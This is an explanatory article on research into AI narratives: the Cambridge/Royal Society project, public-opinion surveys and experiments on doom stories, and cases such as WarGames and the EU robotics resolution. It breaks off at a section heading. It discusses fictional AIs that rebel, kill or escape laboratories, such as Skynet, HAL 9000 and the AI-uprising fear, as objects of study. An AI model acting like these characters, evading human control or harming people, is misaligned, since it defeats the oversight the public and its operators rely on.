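# AI narratives research: how fiction and doom stories shape public fear and AI policy

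## The AI Narratives project and its central claim

AI narratives are the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Scholars include novels and films, but also press coverage, advertising and scientists' descriptions of their own work. The machine can be a robot, an android or a program with no body, as long as someone attributes intelligence to it. Such stories are much older than the technology. In the *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think and speak. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", and its robots destroy their masters. *The Terminator* (1984) tells a similar story, in which a military computer turns on humanity, and British newspapers now illustrate articles on AI safety with pictures of the film's metal killer robot.

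The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, began the AI Narratives project in 2017 to study how stories about AI affect the real technology. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) gives the project's premise, that people notice the features of a technology that stories have made prominent. The project's central claim is that fictional and non-fictional stories together influence how people research, receive and regulate AI, and that the stories most common in the English-speaking West often do so for the worse.

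### How the project came about

The project began with questions raised by a public consultation and by a study of data governance that the Royal Society carried out with the British Academy. For the consultation, in 2016 and 2017, the Society brought AI researchers together with members of the public to talk about machine learning, the technique by which computers learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They discussed uses in health care, marketing and policing, and the question of who would be in control kept coming up.

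Four workshops followed in Cambridge and London, between 16 May 2017 and 3 May 2018. More than 150 people took part, including AI scientists, literary scholars, anthropologists, historians, journalists and politicians. At the first workshop, participants asked which stories about intelligent machines prevail and where those stories came from. The second, two weeks later, covered the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. The third, in July 2017, dealt with the role of the arts and media in AI's development. At the last, the organisers presented their findings to science communicators and artists.

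The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence credits seven people with the resulting report. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, directed the centre. Kanta Dihal coordinated its research, and Sarah Dillon led its programme on narratives and justice. Beth Singler, a research fellow at Homerton College, Cambridge, had made documentary films about AI. Claire Craig was the Royal Society's chief science policy officer, and Jessica Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor were policy advisers on her staff.

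Their report, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, carries the date November 2018. The two institutions released it on 11 December 2018 with a short notice, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). (The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, a feature for the same occasion, puts the release in 2019. That is a slip.)

### Four hopes and four fears

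In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. The descriptions below follow *Scary Robots*, in which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public about all eight.

| Hope | Fear | How the hope turns into the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets people live far longer, perhaps for ever | Inhumanity | In pursuit of more years, a person becomes more machine than human and loses their identity |
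| Ease: machines do the work nobody wants | Obsolescence | People who wanted to be free of work find themselves out of work |
| Gratification: AI supplies pleasure and company | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners smarter weapons and defences | Uprising | The machines turn that power on their owners |

In each pair, people get the hope while they control the machine and the fear once they lose control. Dihal explained in a lecture that the two are so close because fulfilling the hopes requires people to imagine machines with humanlike qualities, and such machines have enough autonomy to refuse.

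*The Terminator* fits the last row closely. Its computer, Skynet, is a defence system, so the story starts from the hope of dominance, with a country giving a machine the means to protect it from its enemies. As Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* summarises the plot, Skynet then becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war that wipes out much of humanity. The weapons are the same, but the country no longer controls them. A defence system powerful enough to be useful against enemies is also powerful enough to threaten its owners, so a storyteller can move from the hope to the fear without adding anything.

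A scheme like this depends on which works its makers chose and how they read them. Gabriel Recchia, then also at Cambridge, offered a partial check at the first workshop with a computational study of the Open Subtitles Corpus, a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles. The Royal Society team reported that he found control, or the loss of it, to be a recurring motif in films about AI. The theme therefore appears in the dialogue of a very large body of film and isn't just a product of two scholars' reading list. Other researchers have classified the material differently. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with critics and writers to classify 115 fictional AI systems by nine elements. Peiro and co-authors (2025) combined word statistics with close reading and identified four representations of AI in film. None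 of these studies measures what audiences take away from the stories.

### The 2020 book and the view from Japan

Recchia's study became a chapter of *AI Narratives: A History of Imaginative Thinking about Intelligent Machines* (Oxford University Press, 2020), which Cave, Dihal and Dillon edited. The book ranges from Homer to recent science fiction and covers the talking android of medieval legend, the artificial slaves of the Renaissance and the speaking automata of the eighteenth century.

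Several chapters show that little of the present argument is new. Davidson, in *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*, describes E. R. Truitt's discussion of the twelfth-century romance *Perceval*, in which two mechanical sentries guard a knight's pavilion. They bar anyone who lacks noble blood and raise the alarm if a woman who is not a virgin tries to enter. The idea of automated surveillance on behalf of the people in charge therefore predates the computer by some eight centuries. Dihal, in a chapter on the machine as slave, finds a contradiction in the idea: owners want a tool, which is less than human, but they also want it to be stronger and cleverer than themselves, which leads them to fear revolt. Cave writes about uploading a mind to a computer, the extreme version of the immortality hope, and credits novelists such as Greg Egan and William Gibson with finding the difficulties: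 whether an uploaded person would stay sane without a body, whether a copy would be the same person, and what happens when the hardware has limits.

These stories are all Western. After 2018 the Cambridge researchers continued with Global AI Narratives, a project funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, to find out whether other regions tell the same ones. They had already given Japan as an example of a different tradition. Like Western writers, Japanese writers tend to give AI a body, but they more often make it a friend or a tool than a servant. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a manga series that ran from 1952 to 1968. According to the Royal Society team, the most frequent image of an intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a blue robot cat, while in the UK it is the Terminator. Two characters are thin evidence about two cultures, but they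 do count against the idea that a story about a capable machine has to be about a hostile one.

### From stories to regulation

The 2018 report starts its argument with the human bodies that storytellers usually give intelligent machines. The team suggests several reasons for this. People take themselves as the model of intelligence, and picture gods and angels in human form too. The machines they imagine do human jobs, and film and television need actors. There are exceptions, such as the benevolent disembodied Minds who govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, but most fictional machines are humanoid, and their portrayal relies on stereotypes: muscular, aggressive males, beautiful females, and, in stock photographs, a man of white plastic with Caucasian features.

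The stories also tend to be extreme, including those that scientists tell. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in a newspaper that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty.

The Royal Society team next argues that most people know little about how AI works, so they form expectations from the applications they have used and the stories in circulation. The team cites the Society's earlier report on machine learning and a House of Lords committee that reported in April 2018. CFI had sent that committee written evidence in December 2017, so the committee is not an entirely independent source.

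The team argues that both inflated hopes and false fears do damage. Inflated hopes encourage developers to promise too much and attract too many investors and funders. When the technology falls short, the public loses confidence in it and in its advocates. Governments that share the hopes may leave an industry alone when it needs rules or support. False fears lead people to turn down useful systems. They also shift debate towards humanoid robots and away from biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure, which are harder to make into a good story. This argument is closely related to the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future) draws attention away from immediate harms such as bias and job loss. Policymakers may absorb the stories themselves or respond to voters who have.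 In both cases they may over-regulate, or spend years on rules for something that never needed them.

The team qualified nearly every step in that chain with "may" or "could". It drew on lessons from nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, though some workshop participants thought fear of nuclear power had done good by pushing engineers to take safety seriously. The word "false" is also a problem, because calling a fear false requires knowing what the technology will do. In 2018 the team wrote that much of what the stories depict was decades if not centuries away, but a reader in late 2026 has far less reason to accept that.

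### Why the Terminator persists

Film finance partly explains why people keep using the image even if it misleads. Studios approve films that resemble past successes, and the team quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that "the system abhors originality". When the report came out, a sixth Terminator film was due the following year. Newspapers face similar pressure on smaller budgets, and editors short of time take familiar, alarming pictures from stock libraries. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, says that a Terminator appeared in every article about the institute's early work on the subject.

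The rest of the explanation is that stories need conflict, and a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull film. The team adds that women and people of colour have had less access to the training, money and platforms that would let them tell different stories. It sees some hope for change, since one unconventional hit gives studios a new model to copy, and streaming services have made it easier for low-budget productions to find a large audience.

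It advises against trying to control public narratives, which would be "neither achievable nor desirable". Instead, it recommends that writers and communicators offer a wider range of stories, with more kinds of author and protagonist, and other pictures of intelligence, such as an ant colony, an octopus or a company. Everyday uses of AI might also make good material. Scientists should say how confident they are in each claim about the future, so that excitement does not depend on hype. Funders should pay for researchers to meet the public, as they did in the machine learning sessions, because people who discuss a technology can make their own stories about it. It also suggests that researchers could open with the Terminator, since everyone knows it, and use its implausibility to introduce the real science. That may work in a lecture hall, but it sits oddly with the other advice because it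 keeps the picture in circulation.

### How much the report can bear

In 2018, the influence of AI stories was mostly a well-informed supposition. The Royal Society team's report brings together discussions from four workshops, and the team says it did not systematically review the literature. The report deals with the English-speaking West, mostly the UK. It also lists research that nobody had yet done, including a study of ten years of media coverage that would compare coverage with public opinion and policy in different countries, and a large quantitative survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers.

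For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from computing, literature, education, AI ethics and other fields. In the online interviews, held in the summer of 2020, they asked which AI stories dominate and which are missing. The scholars described the positive stories as too optimistic or close to magic, and said the negative ones were about superintelligent machines taking over or threats to a person's own livelihood and safety. All of them thought this polarisation unhelpful. The stories they found missing were about gardening and cooking, care for the elderly, conservation, friendship, and what people might want from AI in ordinary life. One scholar spoke of a "story crisis", and the interviewers used the phrase in the paper's subtitle, though they doubted that "crisis" was the right word.

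These interviews support the project less than they seem to. Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believe about the stories, not the stories themselves. They also concede that their interviewees treated the dominant narratives as already known partly because the interview schedule invited them to. The interviews are good evidence that people in the field share the Cambridge diagnosis, but 25 academics are a poor source on whether the public has been misled.

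### Hermann's objection

Isabella Hermann, a Berlin researcher who writes on science fiction, thinks the project misunderstands its material. She made the case briefly in *Terminator won't save us* (2018), an article for HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, and again in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), a letter to the journal that had published Cave and Dihal's four hopes and fears. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) contains her full argument.

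Hermann objects that Cave, Dihal and their colleagues treat science fiction as a kind of forecast, when its makers are writing drama for a human audience. Writers start with the drama and invent whatever AI it needs. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), has a woman's face because the plot fails unless the audience forgets she is a machine. An AI villain has a will of its own because a scriptwriter has no use for a villain without one, so nobody can learn from such a character what real systems will do.

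Hermann reads the machines in these stories as metaphors. Skynet stands for dictatorship and for the helplessness of individuals before powers they cannot influence. HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can stand for organisations that cannot admit a fault and blame human error. *Ex Machina* is about men who build and own women. Hermann particularly objects to Cave and Dihal's recommendation that stories about intelligent machines should broadly match what the technology can do. Hermann accepts this for science communication, but argues that applying it to fiction would remove the metaphors and give novelists a duty that belongs to politicians and scientists.

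One awkward example involves CFI itself, which helped make Singler's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*. The film is meant to inform viewers about machine consciousness, partly through scenes in which a child actor plays an AI trying to escape from a laboratory. That casting makes sense in a thriller, but Hermann asks what a science film gains from it.

The project's members recognise that fiction isn't meant to be taken literally. In the University of Cambridge feature, Dihal remarks that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are a storytelling device, since there would be no story if they worked, and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them. This suggests a reply to Hermann. Whatever the right critical reading of Skynet, the project studies what happens when people such as the picture editor and the naval analyst take the story at face value. Hermann likewise warns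 that literal readings may mislead both the public and policymakers.

The reply does not cover everything the project has said, though. In the same feature, Dillon calls science fiction a body of thought experiments about what might happen in an AI future, and "an important dataset". This is much closer to the forecasting use that Hermann rejects. A thought experiment can be useful even if its author was thinking about something else, but someone has to check it against the technology. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) takes the attack on literal reading further and traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction, but that idea also has to be checked against the technology, because a fear that began in a film can still be correct.

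Hermann and the Cambridge group therefore disagree mainly about what to ask of novelists and film-makers. Both assume that many people take the Terminator literally, but neither can show this by interpreting the films.

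## Do films and doom stories make people afraid of AI?

Many people fear AI, but researchers disagree about why. Some think people learned the fear from fiction. Others, notably the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, think people have their own reasons and films only help them picture what they fear. The disagreement matters in practice because better stories will calm the public only if stories caused the fear.

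### Learned from films, or only illustrated by them

The case for blaming fiction is that people don't keep it separate from what they believe about the real world. J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, who study popular culture and foreign policy, argue that audiences build "synthetic experiences" from fictional material, then understand the world and act in politics partly through them. Their account is quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018). Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, cite experiments in which readers picked up false information from a story and soon afterwards used it in a quiz about the real world. AI ought to be an easy subject for this kind of learning, because most people have little experience of humanoid robots or military computers with which to correct a film. But readers in one of those experiments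 relied less on information from a story when its setting was fantastic.

Carpenter (2013) pointed out in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* that American film and television portray lethal robots in many ways, and that many of these stories do not end in an uprising. Carpenter suspected that the uprising became the usual image because people already worried about machines that kill and chose the story that fitted. On this view, the fear explains the popularity of the Terminator, and the public would be about as worried if it had never seen the film.

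### The "Scary Robots" survey

Cave and colleagues asked 1,078 people in the UK about the Cambridge project's four hopes and four fears, using an online panel that a market research company ran for the BBC. They asked everyone who had heard of AI to describe it as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who did, 42% wrote about computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. Nearly 8% volunteered some anxiety, including 36 people who wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

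Participants then read one-sentence versions of the hopes and fears. The uprising story was familiar to 44% and concerned 45%, while 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely. Obsolescence, in which machines replace people, was better known (55%) and more worrying (51%). Some of the hopes also made people uneasy. For example, 34% felt concerned about AI strengthening their country's military, and only 17% felt excited.

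The uprising item mentioned only computers becoming "more powerful than us", not war or killing, so people could agree with it without believing anything like the plot of *The Terminator*. The obsolescence item covered relationships as well as jobs, which the researchers attributed to an oversight, so the 51% does not measure worry about work alone.

Fear was therefore widespread, but the survey does not show where it came from. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when they described AI. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. This low number does not support Carpenter's view, because the researchers had asked what AI is, and people whose fears came entirely from films could answer that without mentioning a film. The 25% who mentioned robots are not evidence for the opposite view either, since factories have robots too. When the researchers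 did ask whether people had come across the stories, they asked about "the media or in conversation", which does not separate films from newspapers or talk with friends. Cave and colleagues said that 14 mentions were too few to support a conclusion and recommended asking people directly where their ideas had come from.

A smaller result is that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to know the uprising story (39% against 47%). This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the press spreads the fear, and Cave and colleagues found it surprising because tabloids often use Terminator pictures.

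### Does the name "killer robots" frighten people?

Carpenter had asked people for their reasons, though about weapons rather than AI in general. In 2013 the polling company YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans. Carpenter reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* that 55% opposed weapons that choose their own targets, nearly 40% strongly, while 26% supported them at least somewhat. Opponents most often wrote that a machine cannot judge a situation as a person can. They also mentioned accountability, empathy and the chance of error. Soldiers and veterans opposed the weapons more than the general public did, and troops on active duty opposed them most.

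Most of the reasons respondents gave have little to do with *The Terminator*. One worry is that a machine could mistake a group of children for enemy fighters, whereas Skynet, the AI in the film, kills people deliberately. Some respondents used words like "terrifying", and one undecided person wrote of "the terminator in real life".

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused it of using its name to scare people. Carpenter tested this by varying the wording of a survey. Half the sample read about autonomous weapons in dry military language and half read about "lethal robots". A later question used either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The answers barely differed. Carpenter concluded on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

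The test was less sensitive than that conclusion suggests. With 500 people in each group, sampling error alone is about six percentage points, which could have hidden a modest effect. The drier version of the first question also seems to have used the phrase "robotic weapons", so both groups may have had robots in mind before they reached the second question. Still, critics had claimed that the name creates a climate of fear, and the test should have detected an effect that large.

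Young and Carpenter then studied the films themselves. In an experiment they summarised for Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, they asked 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Asking about the films first made no significant difference overall, and neither did the label "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others, and more opposed still if they were asked about the films first.

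Young and Carpenter infer that killer robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population and a strong effect on a small subculture of fans. Neither conclusion follows from their evidence. The experiment had people read a list of titles rather than watch a film, and by then most Americans had been exposed to these films for years. If the films had already shaped people's views, a list would add nothing, and the experiment would have produced the same result. The fans chose what to watch, so people already uneasy about intelligent machines may have sought out films about them, or some third trait may lead to both the unease and the viewing.

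The extra effect of the reminder on fans is better evidence, because Young and Carpenter randomised the order of the questions. It suggests that fans draw on films when prompted, though we can't tell from it what they would have thought if they had never become fans.

It is also unclear how firmly people hold the reasons they give. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter on Duck of Minerva that support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a February 2026 study, treats the question as unsettled. Nearly all the experiments used American respondents, and many described attacks on terrorists, which may have inflated approval. If the way a survey presents these weapons can change people's opinions so easily, a film could in principle change them too.

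### Experiments with films and pictures

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his household robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions about humanlike robots that care for the elderly right after the film and again about two weeks later.

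Those who had seen the robot film were no more willing to use such a robot than those who had not. The difference was 0.16 on a five-point scale, well within chance. What Appel and colleagues did find was an indirect path with three steps:

1. The robot film raised people's sense that they understood what such robots do by 1.00 point.
2. Each point of understanding went with 0.38 of a point more on a scale of how well the robots fitted a person's own life and principles.
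3. Each point on that scale went with 0.79 of a point more willingness to use one.

Multiplying the three gives an indirect effect of about 0.30, and the figure was much the same two weeks later. Only the first link is experimental, because the researchers assigned the films but could not assign understanding or a sense of fit. The other two links are correlations. The total effect was only 0.16, so another effect may partly offset the indirect one. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot can also put people off, but they add that a sample of 56 may have been too small to detect the total effect.

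The study is weak evidence that a film can make people more comfortable with robots, and it doesn't show what a frightening film would do. *Robot & Frank* is gentle, and the researchers accept that a story about dangerous human arrogance might have had the opposite effect.

A 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and co-workers tested the effect of pictures rather than film. Participants read about AI as either a source of social progress or a Pandora's box, and saw either benign robots or menacing characters such as Skynet, from the Terminator films, and the Marvel villain Ultron. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that support for AI was lowest among people who received the warning with a menacing picture, and highest among those who received the hopeful text with a friendly one. So a picture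 of the Terminator beside an article about AI risk may well make the article more frightening, which is a more limited effect than creating the fear.

Brewer and colleagues also surveyed the same Americans more than once during 2020 to track changes in their opinions. Following technology news predicted a change in support for AI, but watching science fiction did so only in combination with other habits, such as following that news or talking about technology with other people. Nader and colleagues (2022) also found a link between science fiction viewing and attitudes to AI. Surveys have found that science fiction viewers are more supportive than other people of several other technologies, including gene editing and therapeutic cloning. If these findings hold, the fans in Young and Carpenter's sample were probably reacting to weapons, and science fiction does not make its audience hostile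 to new technology in general.

### Do doom stories crowd out other worries?

Researchers have tested the effects of news about AI catastrophe more thoroughly than the effects of films, largely because of the distraction hypothesis, the idea that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. Critics who hold this view, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, also argue that talk of human extinction suits technology companies.

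*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American, with 1,500 from the UK. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

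Doom headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, but that increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines should lower concern about immediate harms. The table gives the change relative to the control group.

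| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | +0.18 (five-point scale) | – | +0.12 (five-point); +0.14 (ten-point) |
| Likelihood (ten-point scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (ten-point scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February rise survives the correction. The single fall, in May, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in June with a larger sample. If doom stories reduced people's concern for present harms, most of these numbers would be negative. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

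This is good evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. But participants could rate every risk as serious without having to choose between them. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, and the critics were at least as concerned about those limits. The experiments also measured reactions straight after a few headlines, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of coverage and no direct evidence about fiction.

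### A longer warning, and messages that fail

A longer text can have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans several pages to read and questioned them before and after. Most read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, written either with or without humanlike language, such as saying that a model "thinks". A separate group of 97 read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms.

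The warnings lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society and their confidence that testing can make it safe, while the humanlike wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues report the evidence for these shifts as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society, which is overwhelming evidence of a change, and about 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to a doom story.

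Hou and colleagues had no control group and compared these 97 readers' answers only with their earlier ones. The questions on safety testing also changed between the two surveys, which may explain part of the shift in those answers. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because it rests on one simple question. Together with Carpenter's wording test, the study suggests that people respond much more to the content of a text about AI than to its vocabulary. Readers of the warnings also described a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards, so alarm may lead people to personify machines, just as personifying machines may lead to alarm.

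A message can frighten people without making them willing to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would lead Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed them to 1,063 people, four at a time. Participants picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last overall and reached fourth only among people aged 18 to 24.

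Trippenbach and colleagues work in campaigning and policy, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and in the paper they argue for a communications strategy. They take extinction seriously and would not have wanted this result, which makes it more credible. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so existential risk could come last and still worry people a good deal. They cite polls in which around 60% of respondents are concerned about losing control of AI.

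Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help people imagine losing control of AI, but may make it seem like something out of a superhero story. If so, fiction could leave people less afraid than they would otherwise be, a possibility that both sides of the argument about films tend to overlook. The researchers did not test this idea.

### Public opinion in 2026

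Americans have become warier of AI, and much of their worry has little to do with robots. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs.

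The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. Many people are evidently concerned both about losing control of AI, as in *The Terminator*, and about jobs.

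In March 2020, well before ChatGPT, University of Delaware researchers found that more than half of Americans worried that AI might eventually threaten humanity's existence. Their report, *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, also found that most people supported developing AI and that few expected it to do more harm than good. Films might have created the worry about humanity's survival, but the warnings from AI scientists and company heads that followed ChatGPT came too late to have done so.

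Films don't explain the change in opinion since 2020 very well. The Terminator was as famous then as it is now, yet by 2026 more Americans expected AI to affect society badly than well, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the size of the change is uncertain. About a quarter of adults now use chatbots every day and can judge AI from experience instead of from films. The public also hears warnings from the people who build AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and report that even the heads of leading AI companies are calling for a slowdown.

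## Do the stories change law and policy?

Politicians sometimes mention films and novels when they talk about AI, but the documents behind the best-known cases usually don't show that the stories influenced policy. Only one story, the film *WarGames*, probably helped to produce a rule, and that rule dealt with spies and hackers rather than rebellious machines.

### From a story to a rule

The Royal Society team expected misleading stories to influence the law through officials who believe them or who answer to voters who do. False fears would lead to needless rules, while false hopes would leave too few rules in place. If governments left the industry alone, it might grow slowly for lack of supportive rules, or grow fast in ways that conflict with society's values or end in a damaging bubble.

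A test of whether stories change policy has to distinguish between a politician mentioning a story, the story changing what the politician thinks, and a government adopting a rule it would not otherwise have adopted. People often confuse these. Mentions are easy to find, but they show only that the politician knows the story. Showing that a rule depended on a story requires the paperwork behind the rule and some idea of what officials were already planning.

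The team drew its evidence from three older controversies. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who headed the American atomic energy agency, promised nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", and people still cited the promise decades later as an example of hype. The mushroom cloud and the invisibility of radiation made nuclear power frightening, which influenced how policymakers weighed its risks. Genetically modified crops became a focus for wider anxieties about multinational companies, globalisation and the legacy of colonialism, and the team warned that such anxieties can draw debate away from a technology's risks and benefits. People who saw climate change as a technological problem looked to remedies such as geoengineering, while those who saw it as an environmental problem looked to politics, economics and behaviour.

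These accounts summarise what participants reported at one workshop, and the team says they are mainly about non-fictional stories. The nuclear case is also hard to interpret because Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima were real accidents, and regulators could have tightened the rules in response to them without being influenced by stories.

*AI narratives*, the University of Cambridge's short summary of the project's impact, says that the researchers alerted policymakers and industrial partners to the importance of narratives for policy and regulation, and worked with UNESCO and Boeing. It mentions no law or rule that changed.

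### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, thinking he is playing a game. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it came out. On 8 June, according to an oral history in MEL Magazine, he described the plot to a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Kaplan (2016), a journalist who wrote a history of cyber war, reports that Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think". In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question led to a series of memos and studies that ended 15 months later, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 145.

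Other writers have repeated the story, sometimes in a stronger form. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents it as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington, and the Modern War Institute at West Point published a summary of a talk in which Kaplan told it to cadets. All these versions come from Kaplan, so they count as one piece of evidence.

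The government's papers fit his account but do not confirm it. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), does not mention a film. Its stated reasons for acting are that telecommunications and computing were merging, that foreign nations were already exploiting government systems extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. It set up a steering group of senior officials and gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in protecting government computers.

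An earlier draft, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), shows how the work began. According to its cover note of 7 September, Ken deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan asked his question, and worked from an NSA draft. The note's author warned that adding computers changed the policy's scope significantly and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

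The timing fits Kaplan's version, as does the addition of computers, which Reagan had asked about. But the officials were revising an existing policy, and Congress was pressing for similar changes. In 1985 testimony, GAO, the congressional audit office, recalled that a House subcommittee had called for revised federal guidance in April 1984, five months before Reagan signed the directive. The film probably led a president to ask a question that his officials were well placed to answer. Without the film, a similar directive might have come later or covered less, though these papers cannot show by how much.

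Even this case gives limited support to the argument about AI narratives, because it is nearly the opposite of a false fear leading to bad regulation. The computer in *WarGames* is an AI that cannot tell a simulation from a war and tries to launch real missiles, but Reagan asked about the break-in, and the directive is about interception and unauthorised access. He picked out the realistic part of the plot and checked it with his most senior general, who told him he was right to worry.

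### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017, begins by citing Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek as evidence that people have long fantasised about intelligent machines. A later passage treats Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented for short stories, as directed at the people who design, make and operate robots, on the grounds that the laws cannot be turned into machine code.

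The Parliament's reasons for legislating were practical, and its case for new liability rules would be the same without the references to Frankenstein and Asimov. Robot sales had grown by an average of 17% a year between 2010 and 2014. Members feared that when a machine that learns for itself causes damage, an injured person might be unable to identify anyone who had to pay. They also worried that other countries would set the standards if Europe waited, and they repeatedly insisted that new rules must not stifle innovation.

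Fiction may also have had a less obvious effect on the definitions. The Parliament proposed that a "smart robot" should have "at least a minor physical support", which excludes programs that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The Royal Society team later complained about this kind of focus on bodies. But a resolution on robotics would have dealt mostly with machines that have bodies anyway, and questions of liability often begin with physical damage.

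The European Parliament passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to *Civil law rules on robotics*, its summary of the procedure. The resolution was a request for legislation, not a law, and the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, could refuse it if it gave reasons, as EUbusiness explained before the vote. The Parliament Magazine published a reply arguing that EU rules on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. Frankenstein was more useful to the resolution's critics. In SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a comment for technology lawyers, the writer joked that it was hard to know whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislators.

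### Biden's film and Vance's reading

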